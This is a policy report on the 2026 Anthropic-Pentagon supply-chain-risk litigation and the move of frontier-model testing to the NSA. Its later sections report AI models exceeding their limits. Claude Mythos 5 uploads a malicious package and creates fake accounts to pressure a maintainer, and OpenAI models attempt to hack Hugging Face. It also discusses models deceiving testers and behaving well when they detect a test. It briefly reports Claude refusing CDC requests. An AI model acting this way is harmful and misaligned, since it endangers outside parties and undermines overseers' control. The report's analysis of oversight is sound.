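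The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand general policy. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. In practice, the government's own lawyers usually decide what such a clause allows.

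Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Lin described these private talks as respectful, but the public argument was sharper. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

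Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

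Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a threat to it. The Pentagon could reply that a product can be essential while its supplier's terms are dangerous, since the more an army depends on a product, the more harm the supplier can do by withholding it. But this reply only accounts for a fear that Anthropic would refuse to supply its software. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might secretly sabotage the software, it would have made little sense to force the company to keep supplying it.

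Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

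After the announcement, Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination under the second law until March 19.

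### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memorandum starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. He wrote that such models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. Anthropic then showed that it had no remote access to models on military networks. The government's lawyers shifted to the concern that the company could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. Such training would be much harder to detect than a remote switch.

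The Pentagon also pointed to two incidents. Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for a vendor's approval. Later, during a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about how it was using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, describes press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had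 no objection to that use, but a commander could still reasonably wonder whether it would object to a later one.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, responded on August 28, the day after Lin ruled against the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president who fights badly, but not Anthropic's board. This argument doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to wish the military harm. Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

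Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was sincere, the two limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice. But it is not always clear what they cover. Automatic defenses already fire at missiles faster than a person can decide, and agencies that intercept foreigners' communications also pick up some Americans'. Hegseth did not want a vendor to decide how the limits apply to such cases. He also had reason to worry about precedent, because a department that accepts one company's list of forbidden uses will have trouble refusing the next company's.

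### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that the technology was not ready for autonomous weapons. He told Michael in a January 15 email that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's conduct of operations. Language models sometimes give answers that nobody intended, which is more dangerous when a model acts for long periods without supervision. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

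This resembles an aircraft maker's warning about a plane's maximum speed, which nobody regards as an attempt to command the air force. The comparison is imperfect because an air force may choose to exceed that speed at its own risk, while Anthropic wanted a binding promise. A manufacturer has more reason to want such a promise when the people at risk include civilians who never consented.

Amodei's complaint about surveillance law was that AI changes what the government can learn about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Federal agencies can already buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. Most people were protected because no agency had enough analysts to read all the records, and a capable model removes that protection. A program that combined lawfully bought records into a file on every citizen might count as a lawful use, though Congress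 never considered it. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't settle this, since the disagreement is partly about what the law already forbids. It would be better for Congress to write the rule than for Anthropic to set it through a software license, but Anthropic could answer that it need not sell the capability while Congress decides.

The limits would have been hard to enforce because, as Lin found, they were purely contractual. The military version of Claude included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The limits might still have mattered, because a written ban gives officials grounds to question an order and gives courts something to enforce if a breach comes to light. The same weakness counts against the Pentagon's talk of a veto, because a company has no veto over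 a use that it can neither see nor stop as it happens.

### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's stated bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons are close to the limits that the government had just blacklisted Anthropic for.

One possible explanation is that the limits differ in who interprets them. If OpenAI's terms restate existing law and Pentagon policy, they are compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, and they will loosen if the government loosens either. Sam Altman's remarks to his staff in early March fit this reading. He told them they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. If OpenAI's limits instead go beyond the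 law, the Pentagon accepted from one company roughly what it had called intolerable from another, which would make its argument about operational need less believable.

Outsiders cannot tell which of the two explanations is right because the government blacked out the contract's oversight section. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked to the press and that Lin's order quotes.

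### Two laws against sabotage

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help. Instead, as the law blog Notice & Comment observed, the Pentagon bypassed ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used statute. Hegseth relied on two laws that Congress wrote to keep tampered technology out of government systems. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic under the older law unprecedented.

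| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks through the global technology supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
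| Intended effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product's function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can hear such cases |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law also requires that the supplier get notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay.

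Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her, including the president's order to civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was at war with Iran, and American commanders were reportedly using Claude in the war.

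### The retaliation ruling

In her August 27 decision, Lin first considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had to prove that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could then avoid liability by proving that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech.

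Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the company's risk level rose when it used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly, and that it had taken no action during Anthropic's years of safety advocacy. The second point has some force, since the punishment followed the refusal.

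But Lin noted that the two limits had existed for two years without alarming anyone, and that the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also said they feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have remained a risk even if it had signed.

Lin then found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the older law. Uncontradicted evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on a military system. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in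 particular, and Lin concluded that this claim rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no basis in the statute either, and the government had not described any milder measures it had considered. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security" does not give officials unlimited authority to punish their critics. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other vendors.

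### Can an honest restriction be manipulation?

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

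Lin had examined one such incident from 2025, in which Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nobody at the CDC appeared to suspect malice, though Katsas thought malice did not matter.

Katsas's reading of the statute depends on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposed the designation, quotes his definitions. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Under his reading, Anthropic's conduct fits the statute because the company arranges Claude's behavior through training and the trained model declines certain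 tasks. Katsas wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and the majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

He also answered the evidence that had persuaded Lin, reasoning that a model Anthropic cannot reach is safe from interference only until the Pentagon needs a newer one, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". AI models improve so quickly that a military with last year's version may be at a serious disadvantage, so it depends on the supplier's next round of training. This is the best point in the majority's opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May 19 argument, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply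 equally to OpenAI's and Google's models.

The wording gives the majority some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. But the dictionary definitions are very broad. A company that licenses a program for 500 users would satisfy both verbs, because it controls how the program operates and declines to allow the 501st user. Only the requirements that a designation be necessary and that no milder alternative exist would then prevent an ordinary license from leading to a security designation. The court applied these requirements leniently, saying it owed the department "more deference" on national security and accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude.

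Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must be read with the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the argument she had told the lawyers, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that it had a different kind of threat in mind.

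Henderson's reading seems better. A saboteur is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know what he has done, whereas a vendor that writes its limits into a contract discloses them in advance, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Katsas's point about training still partly holds, because even an honest contract doesn't reveal everything training has put into a model. But that is a reason to test every vendor's models more thoroughly, and gives little support for excluding one vendor over terms it disclosed.

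The courts also disagreed about procedure and motive. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit thought the process afterward was enough, because the department had sent its evidence on March 19, considered the company's response and denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority agreed that Anthropic's safety advocacy is protected speech but held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law, so the two decisions do not conflict on that question.

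They are harder to reconcile on motive. A refused contract term could explain why the Pentagon would exclude Claude from its own systems, but it cannot easily explain why Hegseth would forbid a military boot supplier to deal with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for that broader punishment, which only her case covered.

### Costs and continued dealings

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. These were the company's own worst-case forecasts, and Lin's injunction largely prevented that outcome. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude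 with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude or began to, mostly within a week of Trump's post. After the March injunction, the administration let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, which took this as proof that nobody really feared sabotage.

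The government also kept working with Anthropic on new technology. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model with advanced cyber abilities, and Amodei had talks at the White House that both sides could use to plan joint work. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA was deploying Mythos at about the same time, so part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting a product from a company that the secretary had labeled a danger to the department's systems. Lin counted this against the government. Officials could respond that agencies may accept a risk for a capability they cannot get elsewhere, but they would then be conceding that the risk is manageable.

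The exclusion continued after Lin's August ruling. In early September, OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) noted that the Pentagon still classed the company as a risk, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. After the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Although the designation covers only work for the Pentagon, a contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove that it is not used on any defense project.

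On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. On November 20, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. These cases show that the judges are willing to step in, but full-court rehearings are rare, and three successes are little evidence of how often the judges will do so.

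### What the rulings mean for catastrophic risk

The two disputed limits concern catastrophic risk only marginally. Amodei linked AI surveillance to totalitarianism, and an unreliable model in charge of weapons is a small-scale loss of control. But neither side was arguing about engineered pandemics or an AI system escaping its developers' control. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more for those dangers than the two limits do, because it applies to any restriction a company trains into a model.

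The opinion mentions that Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Under the majority's definitions, this safeguard also counts as manipulating the model to deny a function. No defense secretary is likely to object to most of it. American law bans biological weapons, so a clause allowing "any lawful use" doesn't permit anyone to build one. The difficult requests would come from government scientists doing defensive research, who lawfully study dangerous pathogens and whom a cautious model may refuse to help. The sensible answer is a special version for vetted laboratories. After this ruling, though, a company negotiating how far to loosen the safeguards knows that the government can call a refusal a security threat.

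Loss of control raises a harder case. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model deceives its testers, and withholds it from the military until the lab understands why. The Pentagon would be left with an older version while its rivals moved ahead. On the majority's reading, the lab's reason would not affect whether it had created a supply chain risk, and its only protection would be the secretary's judgment about necessity. A cautious lab might then say less about its doubts or refuse military work from the start, and either way the Pentagon would learn less about the danger.

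Michael's memorandum raised concerns that safety researchers also study, including hidden biases, backdoors and behavior that drifts from what the developer intended. He could have responded more usefully by setting up tough, independent tests for every model the military buys, which would have been a case of absorption. Instead, he treated a problem with the technology as a question about one company's loyalty, while the department kept buying models with the same weaknesses from companies that had raised no objections. The administrative record on Anthropic does not discuss whether the department's existing tests would catch these flaws. The Pentagon may do better testing in secret, but it did not cite any such testing as a reason for the designation.

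In securitization theory's terms, Hegseth presented an American company's contract terms as a threat to the nation and used powers meant for use against saboteurs. Lin rejected that claim, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a narrower form of it. This is close to what Wæver feared, since officials used a security label against a company that was disputing their rules. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin's court that the punishment discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. The designation may not explain why Google accepted an "any lawful use" clause that spring, because Hegseth's January order already required every vendor to accept the clause.

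## The move of US model testing from a civilian institute to the NSA

Until June 2026, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department was mainly responsible for testing frontier models for the US government. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It could not compel companies to do anything. According to NIST announcements, its early work included joint tests with its British counterpart, draft guidance for developers and an international network of similar institutes.

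On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the voluntary agreements with developers, the work on guidelines, and the unclassified tests of capabilities that might endanger national security. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gave the center the new duties of examining foreign AI systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and covert influence, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center's mission no longer included individual rights or the word "safety".

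The announcement did not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also put that risk at a disadvantage, because in 2025 the evidence for it came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments, whereas criminal hacking was already plain to see. The civilian office had therefore narrowed its concerns a year before the NSA took over any of its work. The AI Action Plan made a similar change a month after the announcement.

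By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers and had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations, despite having few resources. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share models before release. The public saw few of the evaluations because the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

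CAISI's best-known public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Two months later it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

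The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

### Claude Mythos and the security of a release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic had not intended to build a hacking tool. It delayed general release and gave early access to about 150 organizations that work on cyber defense so they could repair the flaws before criminals and foreign governments found them.

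Britain's institute also tested the model. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, from first entry to full control. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company's network.

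Before Mythos, releasing a model had mostly been a commercial matter. Afterward, a release might immediately give attackers everywhere the ability to find flaws in the software of hospitals and banks. Governments therefore had good reason to care who received a model first and how long defenders would have to prepare. Security agencies had dealt with software flaws for decades, so officials could see the danger without believing in superintelligence.

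The administration still disagreed about how much time to ask for. An early draft of an executive order proposed a 90-day government preview for security review. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The final version allowed 30 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the first draft, called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

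### How section 3 of the order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a system for reviewing new models.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, must first develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order does not specify. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

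The NSA director then decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. NIST has a consulting role in setting up the system, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about particular models. The order does not mention CAISI.

The next steps are voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when these partners first get the model, which may be well before its public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

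The order also tries to put covered models to defensive use. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

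Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or prior approval for new models. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company that declines the program still can't refuse the label, which the NSA applies using a test the company cannot see or contest. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that companies staying out may face informal pressure. It also expected foreign developers to hesitate before handing a model to an American spy agency.

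Labs had another reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same Congressional Research Service paper. After seeing this, other labs may well treat an invitation from the NSA as mandatory. In August several senators asked how officials would classify models as national security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also feared that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

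The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the threshold covered too few models, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

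The order is mild compared with the powers that Hegseth used against Anthropic. It creates no emergency powers and sets no penalty for refusing. Its more exceptional feature is that an intelligence agency now decides which commercial products deserve special treatment, using a secret standard and with no stated right of appeal.

### What a hacking test leaves out

Cyber benchmarks, which measure what a model can do when told to attack, do not test whether it would help a terrorist make a pathogen or a chemical weapon. CAISI has kept some of that testing. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of using AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

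Loss of control is a larger omission, because it depends on what a model does without being asked. Two models could get the same hacking score even if one stops at the edge of its test environment and the other continues past it. A model that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers might fall below the threshold.

The two dangers overlap, because a system would probably need some hacking skill to break out of a lab's computers or copy itself elsewhere. A cyber threshold should therefore catch many of the models whose escape would be most dangerous. The government would still need other tests to find out whether any of those models was inclined to escape. Such tests are harder to design than checking whether an exploit works, since a model may behave well only because it has detected the test.

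The NSA may be running such tests in secret, though the public text of section 3 does not call for them. The Congressional Research Service views the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety (efforts to give systems human values) to AI security (protecting systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks).

The difference began to matter in practice within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, but needed real effort and help from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Washington and Beijing had spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use. A commentator in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) thought the attempted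 hack was more important news than that argument.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

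Testers had asked these models to attack something, and the companies' mistakes put real targets within reach. Even so, Anthropic judged in its September assessment that the behavior was misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they were doing. Loss of control could now be demonstrated on a small scale. A high hacking score would have shown that a model could break into a company, but not that it would disregard signs that the company was real.

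Government testers also had trouble. In a July test by the British institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Moving tests to the NSA could reduce such accidents, since the agency has long experience isolating dangerous software from outside networks. Isolation would protect outsiders only during testing, however, and a model that ignores warning signs would still be dangerous after its release.

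### How the government responded to the incidents

The White House finalized its testing framework at the start of August, weeks after the first break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The break-ins cannot explain the timing, because the June order had already set a deadline of August 1. They may have changed the framework's content, but outsiders can't check this without the text.

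*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials also worked secretly with the companies on further safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, to include rules on model containment, which the cyber benchmark omits. He pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his proposal directly to the Hugging Face incident.

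In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November his administration had not said how it would check that they complied, ABC News reported, though he had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy and tasked him with keeping the United States in the lead.

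Officials did react to a loss of control, so the subject was still on the agenda despite the security framing. But they relied mainly on promises from the companies whose models had caused the trouble. For hacking ability, by contrast, the president had given an agency a legal mandate, a deadline and a decision to make.

### The halt on publication

On June 9, one week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The newspaper's sources were several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction and cited national security, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

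Cairncross had influence over CAISI before the order. Around April, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The Mythos announcement and the director's abrupt removal came in April.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to both men, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role, but he asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside it and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He defended openness as a way to compete with China, one of the administration's own goals. He argued that open findings help later researchers, that American labs had come to trust NIST's experts, and that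 CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and where DeepSeek's are unsafe.

CAISI published again on July 23, releasing *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos had been the first to finish, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes also said that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive operations.

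This report is hard to reconcile with the argument that evaluations must stay secret because they guide attackers. It publicly disclosed that a model due for free download within days would cooperate with criminals. The best defense of publishing it is that anyone could soon have discovered this from the downloaded model, so the warning helped defenders more than attackers. A company can still repair or restrict a closed American model, so officials have a reason to keep its weaknesses secret for a while. But the report is also consistent with a simpler rule that the government publishes whatever makes Chinese models look worse. Nobody has shown that Budd's letter led to the report.

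The center, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October, has continued to publish on methods. On November 24, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and opened the draft guidance to public comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Researchers can therefore still discuss with the government how to measure a danger, but they no longer learn what the government found when it measured the leading American models.

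The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, and that Congress had been asking since August why the publishing had stopped. I have found no sign that the White House had lifted the instruction by early December.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters reported that the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center still has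 a role in testing models before deployment.

### The unpublished framework

The framework completed in August, which is separate from the classified benchmark, sets the terms on which companies let the government examine their models. According to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*, officials briefed a group on August 4 that reportedly included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, and sources said the document might remain confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on September 10.

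Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had requested the text on August 7 under freedom of information law. On September 1 it sued four government bodies, also seeking the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office still declined to hand over key documents after the agreement. No later developments are known, so the framework and the halt on publication appear unchanged as of December 2026.

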